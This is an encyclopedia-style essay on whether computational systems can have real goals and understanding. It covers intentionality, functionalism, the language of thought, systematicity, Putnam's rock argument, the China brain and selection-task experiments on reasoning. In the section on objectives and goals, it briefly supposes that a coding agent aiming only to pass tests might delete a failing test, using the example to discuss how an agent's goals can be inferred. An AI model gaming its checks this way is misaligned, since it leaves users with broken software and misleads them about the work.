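# Whether computational systems can have genuine goals and understanding

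## What it means for a machine to have a goal or to understand

People often say that a computer wants a password, knows where they live or has understood a question. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences can ever be literally true. Some hold that a machine with the right internal organisation would have beliefs and wants in the same sense as a person. Others hold that machines are only easy to describe this way, and that the people who build and use them do the knowing and wanting. The dispute began in the philosophy of mind and language, and now also draws on experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

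Chess-playing computers have been a standard example for more than fifty years. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how an opponent should predict such a machine's moves. Tracing its circuits would be hopeless, and the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to follow step by step. The opponent does better to assume that the machine has certain information about the board, has the goal of checkmate, and will pick the move that best serves that goal. The information can then easily be called the machine's beliefs, and the goal its desire. Dennett thought it misplaced to worry about whether the machine *really* has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same whatever we call these states. But he was defining a class of systems by how people can usefully predict them, which leaves open whether the machine itself has beliefs and desires.

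The claim that a chess program "wants to win" raises three separate questions. The first is whether anything inside the machine is about the game, such as a pattern in its memory that stands for a knight on a particular square. The second is whether the machine understands chess. The third is whether winning is the machine's own goal or only a goal of the people who wrote the program and play against it.

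Something can be about the world without understanding it or having goals. An encyclopedia, for example, is about thousands of things but doesn't understand them or want anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) similarly treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but they find the evidence for a mind with beliefs, desires and intentions inconclusive.

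Understanding is the hardest of these notions to define. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that researchers in different disciplines use the word differently and so risk misunderstanding one another. Understanding seems to take more than having the right information. Dennett imagines a man who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but knows no English. He possesses the information in some sense, but he can't use it. Understanding also seems to take more than giving right answers. A child who recites that twelve twelves are 144, but has no idea how to find thirteen twelves, has only learned a sentence. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance, which is how a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. A system that solves a familiar puzzle but fails when someone rewords it probably lacks the competence, though a capable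 system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

### Aboutness, original and derived

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. The resemblance to "intending" misleads people, because a fear of dogs and a belief about the weather have intentionality just as an intention to go shopping does. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term is medieval and comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived it in 1874.

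According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano's programme had three parts. The first is that states such as believing, loving and desiring are directed at something other than themselves. The second is that the objects of these states have a peculiar status, which Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Scholars still dispute what the phrase means, but part of the puzzle is that the object need not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. Dennett and Haugeland observe that the object of the want can't be the *idea* of the diamond, because the person already has that. The third part, which is what most philosophers mean by "Brentano's thesis", is that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do.

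If he was right, the question about machines is settled, because a computer is a physical thing and so nothing in it could be about anything. But a brain is also a physical thing, and most philosophers now want a theory on which brains can have thoughts. The sentence "Napoleon died on Saint Helena" is also a counterexample, since it is about Napoleon but is not a mental phenomenon.

A common reply is that sentences are about things only in a lesser sense. Ink on a map stands for a river only because mapmakers and walkers use it that way. This is *derived intentionality*, which a thing gets from the people who use or interpret it. A walker's belief that the river lies ahead seems different, since it is about the river whether or not anyone interprets the walker. Aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation or purposes is called *original intentionality*. On this view, the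 chess computer's intentionality is derived, like the map's. Some of its states are about the board, and it has the goal of beating its opponent, but only because people built it and treat it as a chess player.

Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a vending machine that enters an internal state, Q, when someone inserts an American quarter. If a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, people say that it has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is then shipped to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was struck from the same stock as the quarter, so the mechanism responds to both in the same way. Its owners there want it to accept quarter-balboas, so it now makes a mistake when an American quarter puts it into Q. The machine works exactly as it did before, but what counts as a mistake has changed because its users' purposes have changed.

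Believers in original intentionality say that, unlike with the vending machine, there is a fact about what a person believes, whatever anyone wants to use the person for. Dennett rejects this sharp distinction, arguing that natural selection in turn produced human intentionality. Even if his opponents are right, the vending machine shows only that one simple artefact has merely derived intentionality. It does not show that no artefact could have original intentionality, and Dennett and Haugeland remark that the case for this further claim is a persuasive theme and "not really an argument".

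A goal can come from someone else without its intentionality being derived. Parents instil in a child the wish to be polite, and the wish is still the child's. A state's intentionality is derived if, and only if, its being about something still depends on other people's purposes.

The *content* of a state or sentence is what it represents, and so what would make it true or accurate. A map's content might be that a bridge lies north of a church, and the map is wrong if a flood has carried off the bridge. Content is finer-grained than the object a thought is about. A man may believe that his neighbour Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. For the arguments about machines, a *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour and can be wrong. Someone crossing a dark bedroom relies on a remembered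 layout, and may walk into a chair that a visitor has moved. The possibility of error is the most important of these conditions. Smoke is a reliable effect of fire, but it cannot be wrong about fire, and Millière and Buckner treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere effect.

### Belief and desire

A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the window is shut and another wants it shut. Philosophers usually distinguish the two attitudes by their *direction of fit*, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. A customer carries a list round a shop while a detective follows and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the customer's list doesn't match the basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, he should change the list. John Searle later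 extended the contrast to states of mind in general. A belief is meant to fit the world, while a desire moves its bearer to make the world fit the desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

A dog that hears keys in the lock runs to the door. It seems to believe that its owner is outside and to want a walk. When a neighbour comes in instead, the dog drops the belief but still wants a walk, so it goes to the next person wearing a coat. A thermostat has a crude counterpart of each state. Its metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and if the strip doesn't match the room, an engineer should adjust the strip. If the room is colder than the dial setting, the boiler comes on and warms the room. This difference in which side should change to produce a match is called direction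 of fit. Hardly anyone concludes that the thermostat *wants* warmth, which suggests that direction of fit is at best part of what makes a state a desire.

The idea of direction of fit has critics among philosophers too. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, cite the common formula that beliefs "aim to track the world" while desires aim to impose themselves on it. We should be cautious about using this formula to decide whether machines have goals, because aiming at something looks very much like having a goal. The distinction is safer, and still useful, when read as a description of what changes when a state and the world don't match.

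According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory ties desire to action, in the spirit of Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Someone can crave a mango but not care to go shopping for one when there are none in the house, so the theory requires only a disposition to act.

### Whether these questions can leave out consciousness

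A state is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Most philosophers hold that explaining aboutness would not by itself explain consciousness, and many treat the two as separate subjects. They have some reason to, since a person in dreamless sleep still has beliefs about the world, such as that grass is green.

Others deny that aboutness is independent of consciousness. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, conscious experience is the source of intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a strong and a moderate version. The strong version, which few defend, is that all intentional states consist in conscious experience. It has obvious difficulty accounting for the sleeper's belief about grass. The moderate version, which has many more supporters, is that some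 intentional states are not conscious but get their aboutness at least partly from states that are. Searle, for instance, takes an unconscious belief to be a disposition to have a conscious thought.

If the moderate version is true and today's machines are not conscious, any aboutness they have derives from conscious minds, and so do their beliefs and goals. This is a serious objection, since Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. But it leaves open whether other machines could have goals. A future machine might be conscious, and the theory's defenders usually present it as a claim about the intentional states that actually exist, which leaves room for other possible kinds. Researchers who test models for representations or goals without settling whether the models are conscious are in effect assuming that the theory is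 false, and a positive result will not persuade those who accept it.

### How engineers build a language model and an agent

A language model is a neural network, many layers of simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In *pretraining*, engineers run the network over a body of text, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives "be" a probability of 0.9 after "To be or not to", the penalty is about 0.1; if it gives "be" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

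The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *posttraining*, engineers train it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of alternative replies. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score based on human judgement or an automatic check, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

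To make an *AI agent*, engineers place such a model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. An agent fixing faulty software may read a file, change a line, run the tests, get an error and try again, for hours if necessary.

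### Objectives, instructions and goals

Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever the code it writes passes a set of tests. A customer then tells an agent built on the model to repair a payroll program. The reward for passing tests is a *training objective*, which the training software computes and uses to adjust the network. The software stops using it when training ends, and the finished network may not represent it at all. The customer's request is an *instruction*, which is text in the model's input. The agent's *goal*, if it has one, would be a state of the system that represents an outcome and steers the agent's behaviour towards it.

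The agent's goal might be to produce a payroll program that works, to pass the tests, or to win the customer's approval. It may also have no single goal, only a large stock of habits that usually produce decent code. Under ordinary circumstances, the agent would behave the same way in all of these cases. Its behaviour could differ when circumstances change, for instance when it can edit the tests. An agent that aims to pass the tests might delete one that fails, while an agent that aims for a working program would leave it alone. A single deletion would not prove that the agent's goal is to pass the tests, because a bad habit could also cause it. An investigator would need to vary the circumstances many times or look inside the network.

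People often wrongly infer a system's goal from its training objective. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a language model can only predict tokens because engineers trained it to do so. That argument leaves out posttraining, and it treats the pressure that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but a man eating a mango need not be thinking of descendants. People make the same mistake when they draw the opposite conclusion, that a model must *want* reward because engineers trained it with reward.

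Instructions are a subtler case. A taxi driver who hears an address takes on the goal of getting there, and it becomes the driver's own goal for the trip, although it came from the passenger. An agent might take on an instruction in the same way. But the driver also wants to earn a living and avoid a crash, and fits the trip in with those goals. Patrick Butlin, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, counts some systems built on language models as agents, but he thinks a system has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of goals through learning. Most current agents do not meet these conditions, since their designers specify their goals.

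One practical reason to care about these distinctions is the worry that people will state a purpose badly and a capable machine will achieve it as stated. This is called the King Midas worry, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

Moral standing is another reason. If a machine has desires of its own, thwarting them might wrong it, and people would owe it moral consideration. Some philosophers would add that the machine must also be able to feel for this to be true.

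## The computational theory of mind

The best-known argument that a machine could have beliefs and goals comes from the *computational theory of mind*, the view that thinking is computation over representations. Its defenders hold that a brain literally computes, as a laptop does, with neurons in place of silicon chips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, this was the orthodox view in cognitive science for many years, though it now has several rivals. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, counts the success of artificial systems at some learning, reasoning and language tasks as part of the support for the theory. That support is indirect, because a machine that does a task shows only that computation can do it, and people might do it some other way.

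### Turing's machine

The theory needs an exact notion of computation, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. He started from a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the process to its simplest parts. A *Turing machine* has an endless tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner reads one cell at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A table specifies what the scanner does (write, erase, or move one cell left or right) and which state it enters next, based only on its current state and the contents of the cell.

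A machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes by following a very small table of instructions. In state 1, if the scanner is on a stroke, it moves right and stays in state 1. If it is on a blank, it writes a stroke and enters state 2, where it stops. Starting at the left end of three strokes, the machine finishes with four, although the table refers only to strokes and blanks, not to numbers.

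Turing argued that some machine of this kind could carry out any step-by-step procedure with symbols that a person could, and almost everyone since has agreed. He also proved that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a coded copy of the other machine's table. A personal computer can do the same until it runs out of memory. So if thinking is a computation of this kind, an ordinary computer with enough memory could carry it out. Whether the computer would then have a mind is a further question, and those who think it would usually appeal to functionalism.

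### Putnam's functionalism

When Hilary Putnam brought the computational theory into philosophy in 1967, philosophers had two leading accounts of what a mental state is. Logical behaviourists held that it is a disposition to behave in a certain way. But a mental state rarely leads to a particular behaviour on its own. A woman who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but leave it at home if she enjoys getting wet. Identity theorists held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. But if pain is a certain activity in human neurons, a Martian made of silicon could never be in pain, even if it winced and nursed its injuries.

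Putnam proposed *functionalism*, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. The role includes the inputs that cause the state, its effects on other mental states, and the behaviour it produces together with them. Pain, for example, is whatever state is usually caused by injury and in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop and attempts to get away. What the system is made of doesn't matter, just as a clock may run on a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal. Physically different systems can therefore be in the same mental state, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*.

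The Martian is imaginary, so it can't show that any silicon system has a mind, or even that one could have the organisation of a human mind. It shows at most that being made of silicon doesn't obviously prevent a system from having a mind. Some scientists also doubt that psychologists should ignore what a mind is made of. Computational neuroscientists build their models around specific properties of neurons, and those models would not apply to a creature that lacked those properties. Computationalists worry that researchers who build such detailed models lose sight of thinking itself.

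Functionalism is a claim about what mental states are, whereas the computational theory is about how thinking works. Someone could accept that human thinking is computation but deny that everything running the same computation thinks. The case for machine minds therefore needs the claim that any system carrying out certain computations has a mind, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls computational sufficiency.

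Putnam's version of functionalism identified each mental state with a single internal state of something like a Turing machine, in which chance can affect which state comes next. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised two problems for it. Such a machine has only finitely many internal states, but a person can in principle have infinitely many thoughts: that Anna is tall, that Anna's mother is tall, that Anna's mother's mother is tall, and so on. The states also have no parts, so nothing connects the state of thinking that John loves Mary with the state of thinking that Mary loves John, although anyone who can have one of these thoughts can have the other.

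### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor's solution was to look at the symbols on the tape instead of the states of the scanner. A machine with a few internal states can write an unlimited number of strings, each made of parts. He proposed that people think in a *language of thought*, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences inside the head. The Mentalese words JOHN, LOVES and MARY can form JOHN LOVES MARY or MARY LOVES JOHN, and the meaning of each sentence depends on its words and how they are combined.

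On this theory, believing something means standing in a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence, and wanting it means standing in a different relation to a sentence with the same meaning. The mind draws conclusions from the sentence when the person believes it, and looks for ways to make it true when the person wants it. Mentalese need not be English, and some thinking may not use sentences at all. Elisabeth Camp has suggested that baboons track who outranks whom with something more like a branching tree.

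### How shape can keep step with meaning

Thoughts tend to follow one another in ways that make sense. Someone who believes a bridge closes whenever the river floods and then hears that the river has flooded concludes that the bridge is closed. The meanings of the first two beliefs seem to explain why the third follows. But a neuron or a chip responds to chemicals and voltages, and it is hard to see how it could respond to a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's central question was how rationality is mechanically possible.

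His answer came from logic. In the nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege worked out how to state rules of inference that mention only the shapes of symbols. Similarly, Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, point out that rules about decimal numerals can capture addition. A child who adds 7 and 5 by writing 2 and carrying 1 is following a rule about digits, and the result still names the right number.

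Reasoning can work in the same way. Suppose a device stores strings of characters and can tell whether two characters have the same shape. It follows three instructions:

1. Find a stored string that contains an arrow.
2. Compare the characters to the left of the arrow with each of the other stored strings.
3. If one of those strings matches exactly, store the characters to the right of the arrow as a new string.

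An engineer loads the device with P→Q, Q→R and P. The device finds P→Q, matches the P to the left of the arrow with the stored P, and stores Q. It then finds Q→R, matches its Q with the stored Q, and stores R.

Now let P mean that the river has flooded, Q that the bridge is closed and R that the school bus is late. Let the arrow mean "if … then" in the logician's sense, so that P→Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. With these meanings, the device has inferred that the bus is late, using the rule that logicians call *modus ponens*. If P→Q and P are both true, Q must be true as well, because otherwise P→Q would be false. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so if the device starts with only truths, it will never store a falsehood, however long it runs.

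This result depends on the rule. If an engineer changed the device to match the characters on the right of the arrow and copy those on the left, then given P→Q and Q, it would store P. It would therefore record that the river had flooded even if the council had only closed the bridge for repairs. The new rule is just as mechanical, but it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A machine sensitive only to the shapes of its symbols respects their meanings when its rules suit those meanings. Programmers or a training process can give a computer such rules, while a brain would have to get them from evolution and learning.

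Deduction is the easiest case for the theory. Fodor himself doubted that computation of this kind could explain how people find the best explanation for what they observe. A detective who finds mud on a carpet must judge which of thousands of beliefs are relevant and which account of the mud is simplest. Relevance and simplicity seem to depend on how a belief relates to everything else the detective believes, whereas the device processes only the parts of a few strings. Some critics reply that a suitable program can take account of such relations. Others think that people get by with rough shortcuts, or that the mind consists of many specialised modules, each handling only a small range of information.

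### Systematicity and neural networks

In the 1980s *connectionists* began to model the mind with neural networks, and many of them hoped to explain thought without sentences in the head. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this could not work. Their main argument starts from the *systematicity* of thought, the fact that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others built from the same parts. A language of thought would easily explain this, because anyone who has the words and grammar for JOHN LOVES MARY can also form MARY LOVES JOHN.

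A network with one unit for each whole thought offers no such explanation, since an engineer could include the unit for one thought and leave out the other. Separate units for John, Mary and loving do not help, because the same three would be active for both thoughts. The engineer might add units for roles, such as John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved. But suppose someone thinks both that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. If the active units indicate only that John and Bill are doing something, that it is being done to Mary and Sally, and that there is both loving and hating, they do not specify who loves whom. A unit for every complete combination would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences.

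An engineer could instead build a network that stores structured symbols and follows rules for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this possibility, but said that such a network would only implement a language of thought. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, their theory is not an alternative to Fodor's.

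Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never given up on structure, and that several had already tried to represent it in networks. More such models followed, though *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) called it generally unclear whether these models met the challenge. Experimental evidence was also mixed. *Systematicity* describes a comparison in which people generalised from the structure of a problem more fully than two widely used kinds of network did, but a third kind, designed to process relations, overcame this limitation. Other critics have argued that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

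In a later study that bears directly on the dispute, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard type of network specifically to combine familiar parts in new ways. *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni's short account of the work for ICREA, gives the example of a network that already knows the word "twice" and can interpret "to tiktok twice" as soon as it is given the new verb "to tiktok". Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people. Purely symbolic models were systematic but too rigid, and ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the specially trained network was both systematic and flexible enough to generalise as people do.

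So a network can become systematic through training, without an engineer designing it around symbols. But Lake and Baroni trained specifically for this ability, and their result does not show that every kind of training would produce it. Fodor could also reply that the network had developed structured symbols of its own, and we could not tell from its answers alone whether he was right. Whether a network has such symbols matters a great deal to a psychologist studying how people think. It matters less to whether a machine could think, because a neural network computes with or without a language of thought, and usually runs on an ordinary digital computer.

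### Whether a rock computes

The computational theory assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical object carries out. By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism, and he argued that under a natural way of matching objects to computations, even a rock carries out far too many. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

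A machine could have just two states, A and B, and alternate between them. A rock's surroundings change it slightly all the time, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. The rock's condition in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 can therefore be given a different name, r1 to r7, and each of these can be labelled A or B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
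|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If "A" means "r1, r3, r5 or r7", and "B" means "r2, r4 or r6", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine should. Other labels would match the rock to any other machine of this simple kind. If a mapping like this were enough to carry out a computation, and carrying out the right computation were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds. John Searle similarly argued that some pattern of molecules in his wall matches the structure of the word-processing program WordStar.

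The mapping is too easy to construct because Putnam can choose the labels after seeing what the rock did. A lamp with a push button also has two states, on and off, and each press switches it from one to the other. If someone presses the button once a minute for seven minutes, the lamp goes through the same alternating sequence as the rock. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:03, the lamp would have stayed as it was, whereas the rock would still have gone into r4 and been labeled B. Chalmers concludes that a system implements a computation only if it has the right *counterfactual* structure, meaning that for every combination of state and input in the machine's table, including those that never arose, it would move to the right next state.

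Chalmers then identifies loopholes in his own condition. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would meet the condition for any machine that takes no input. The clock makes the sequence of states dependable, and the dial's unused settings can stand for states that never came up. He takes this to show that machines without input are too simple to describe a mind. A similar method works for machines with input if the object also records everything it receives. For example, suppose a program tests whether each number it receives is prime but always outputs zero. A box that only outputs zero would count as running that program if it also had a dial and a record of its inputs.

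To rule this out, Chalmers requires the states of the computation to have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and change in the right way in response to the others. An object could still meet these requirements trivially by copying the whole previous state into each of its parts. But an object with three parts would then triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original size, which rocks and walls can't do. Chalmers admits that the account is unfinished, since such an object remains logically possible, and since some real computers move their data around instead of keeping each part in a fixed region.

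Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period any ordinary object goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does on one run. Chalmers can accept this, since he denies only that such a sequence is enough for a mind. He says that a videotape of his life would go through the right sequence but would not be thinking. Chalmers sees a difficulty about consciousness, which he credits to Tim Maudlin. If a connection in the brain is carrying no signal, it is hard to believe that blocking it would change what a person feels. The difficulty seems less serious for beliefs and goals. For example, someone who copied out one side's moves from an old chess game, and would have made the same moves whatever the opponent did, would not be trying to win.

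### The China brain

In 1978 Block described a system that has the right counterfactual structure but still seems to have no mind. He imagined giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and a simple instruction to follow when certain signals arrive. The radios connect them to one another and to an artificial body. For an hour, the population reproduces the functional organisation of a human mind. If the body stubs its toe, messages pass among the citizens, and the body cries out and hops. Functionalism seems to imply that the system as a whole is in pain. Block doubted that it had any mental states, and especially that it felt anything.

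Putnam's original theory included a condition that would exclude such cases, which was that no creature in pain can have parts that are themselves organised in the right way to feel pain. Block found this arbitrary, because if tiny intelligent beings turned out to be operating the particles in a woman's body, nobody would conclude that she had never felt pain.

Functionalists more often accept that the China brain would have a mind and try to explain why this is hard to believe. People picture the citizens with their radios and notice that none of them is in pain, but it doesn't follow that the whole system isn't. A single neuron doesn't feel pain either, and a visitor small enough to walk around inside a brain would see only cells affecting one another. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who runs a program by hand. The person's brain and the marks on the paper are separate causal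 systems, so there could be two minds, and the person would not share the other's thoughts.

This reply shows that the intuition may be mistaken, but it gives no reason to think the China brain has a mind. Anyone who trusts the intuition more than the case for functionalism can reasonably reject functionalism. The example is most persuasive about feelings. It is less strange to suppose that the whole arrangement has information about where the body is and uses it to guide the body home.

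### What the symbols are about

Even if the computational theory survives all these objections, it does not explain why a thought is about one thing and not another. The device that stored P→Q, Q→R and P concluded R, and on the reading given above it was reasoning about a river, a bridge and a bus. But P could equally mean that Anna has a fever, Q that she is staying in bed and R that she will miss the concert. The device would go through the same steps, and they would be just as valid. Neither the symbols' shapes nor the rules determine which reading is correct. The meaning came from whoever assigned it, so the device's intentionality is derived.

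Stephen Stich and Hartry Field concluded that psychologists should study the symbols and leave out their meanings. Most people would find this hard to accept, because what someone wants seems to affect what they do. A man who wants water goes to the sink, and if he wanted orange juice he would go to the fridge. Yet if the shapes of his symbols are enough to make him move, their meanings may seem to have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares meaning to the shadow of a moving car, which follows a regular path although its position at one moment does not cause its position at the next. Fodor replied that processes involving shapes are how a desire for water has its effects, much as moving gears are how a clock keeps time.

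Fodor's reply assumes that the man's symbols already mean something, and a separate theory has to explain how they could. Searle uses his Chinese room argument to draw the stronger conclusion that running a program could never be enough for understanding.

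## Evolved modules and the human case

The computational theory leaves open which computations human brains carry out, and why. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that the mind is a set of specialised mechanisms that evolved by natural selection because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Some of them reason about objects, plants or other people's minds, and others produce fear, disgust or affection. People are the clearest example of something that both understands and wants. If human understanding and wants come from different mechanisms, a machine might have one without the other.

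Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argues that a general-purpose learner would have fared badly in the conditions humans evolved in. No single standard of success covers both finding food that nourishes and finding trading partners who repay favours, so a creature that learned only by trial and error would have no general way to tell which trials were errors. Mistakes about food or partners were also harmful. This argument makes specialised mechanisms plausible, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how specialised they might be. Cosmides expected experiments to settle the matter.

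### Two meanings of "module"

Psychologists call a specialised mental mechanism a *module*, but they disagree about how isolated it must be from the rest of the mind. The strict sense comes from Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he gave, though he didn't require a module to have all of them:

- **Domain specificity:** it handles one kind of material, such as speech.
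- **Mandatory operation:** it runs whether or not the person wants it to.
- **Limited central accessibility:** the person has little awareness of its intermediate steps.
- **Fast processing:** it works quickly.
- **Informational encapsulation:** it can't use most of what the person knows.
- **Shallow outputs:** it delivers something simple, such as a shape, and leaves the interpretation to other systems.
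- **Fixed neural architecture:** it uses particular circuits in the brain.
- **Characteristic breakdown:** damage to it causes a distinctive pattern of problems.
- **Characteristic development:** it matures in children in a typical order and at a typical pace.

Encapsulation matters most for the dispute about reasoning. Two equal lines can look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system seems unable to use what that person knows. Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he contrasted them with the "central" systems that form beliefs and make decisions.

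Pinker uses the word "module" more loosely. He explains in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that he means something like the organs of the body, which have different functions but constantly affect one another. A module for sexual attraction, for example, might get information about who is a sibling from a system that recognises kin. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) also defines modules by functional specialisation instead of Fodor's criteria. Peter Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, describes a mind that is largely but not wholly modular. In his *Author's Response* to critics, he adds that natural-language sentences combine the outputs of different modules, which accounts for some of the flexibility of human thought. A sentence such as "the keys are by the blue wall" could combine information about colour and about the layout of a room.

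Evidence that people have a specialised way of reasoning about some subject would therefore support Pinker's kind of module, but it would not show that the mechanism cannot draw on anything else they know.

### The selection task

The best-known experiments on specialised reasoning use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. An experimenter shows people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, G, 7 and 8. The experimenter asks which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other."

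The answer is A and 8. The rule would be false if the A had a number other than 7 on its back, or if the 8 had an A. The 7 can't make the rule false, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 7. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) put the usual rate of correct answers at about 10%. Most people choose A and 7, or A alone.

People do much better when they imagine being a police officer who must enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer is over 19. They check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. Many psychologists thought this was because the rule was familiar, and people could remember or easily imagine someone breaking it. Cosmides thought it was because the rule describes a *social exchange*, in which someone must give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit. Cooperation of this kind could not have evolved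 unless people could detect cheats, who take the benefit without doing either. She proposed that humans have a specialised procedure for finding them.

To separate the two explanations, Cosmides invented rules that nobody could have met before. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that men had to earn, and the tattoo was the requirement. In another, the rule only described a pattern, for instance because tattooed men lived in a different place and ate what was available there. Students looked for violations of the rule in both stories.

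She also reversed the exchange rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Someone applying logic would check the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava, neither of whom can be a cheat. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man who is eating cassava and the man without a tattoo.

Each experiment had 24 Harvard students. Two experiments presented the exchange as a law, and two presented it as a private bargain. The figures below for rules that were not exchanges come from the experiments with the original wording.

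| Rule | Cards chosen | Law | Private bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange | Possible cheats (also the logical answer) | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar exchange, reversed | Possible cheats | 67% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar exchange, reversed | Logical answer | 4% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar, not an exchange | Logical answer | 21% | 25% |
| Letters and numbers | Logical answer | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar rule about transport | Logical answer | 46% | 38% |

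Familiarity can't explain these results, because students did better on strange exchanges than on a familiar rule about transport. The reversed rule also shows that exchange stories don't simply make people more logical. But the story may have led students to take the reversed rule to mean that *only* men with tattoos may eat cassava, which would make their choice logically correct. The results might then depend on how people understand a sentence, not on a special procedure for catching cheats.

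### An explanation without cheats

Sperber and colleagues argue that people solve or fail the task in the course of understanding the rule. A listener works out what a statement implies until it seems relevant enough, and then stops. "If there is an A, there is a 7" suggests that some cards have both, so people turn over the A and the 7. In other contexts, people use an "if" sentence to deny something. If Peter asks whether there is any cheap champagne, and Mary says, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive", she means that there is none. Someone checking Mary's claim would look at the champagne and at the cheap bottles, which correspond to the correct cards.

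People should therefore be able to solve the task on any subject if the context makes the exception easy to imagine and important. Sperber and colleagues tested this in four experiments that did not involve cheating on an exchange. In one, the prince of an imaginary country claims that it has no serious economic problems. One group of students had to test his statement that if a person is of working age, they have a job. The statement seems to deny that unemployment exists, and 70% chose the correct cards. A second group saw the same four cards, but the prince said that if a person is older than 65, they have no job. Only 25% of this group chose correctly.

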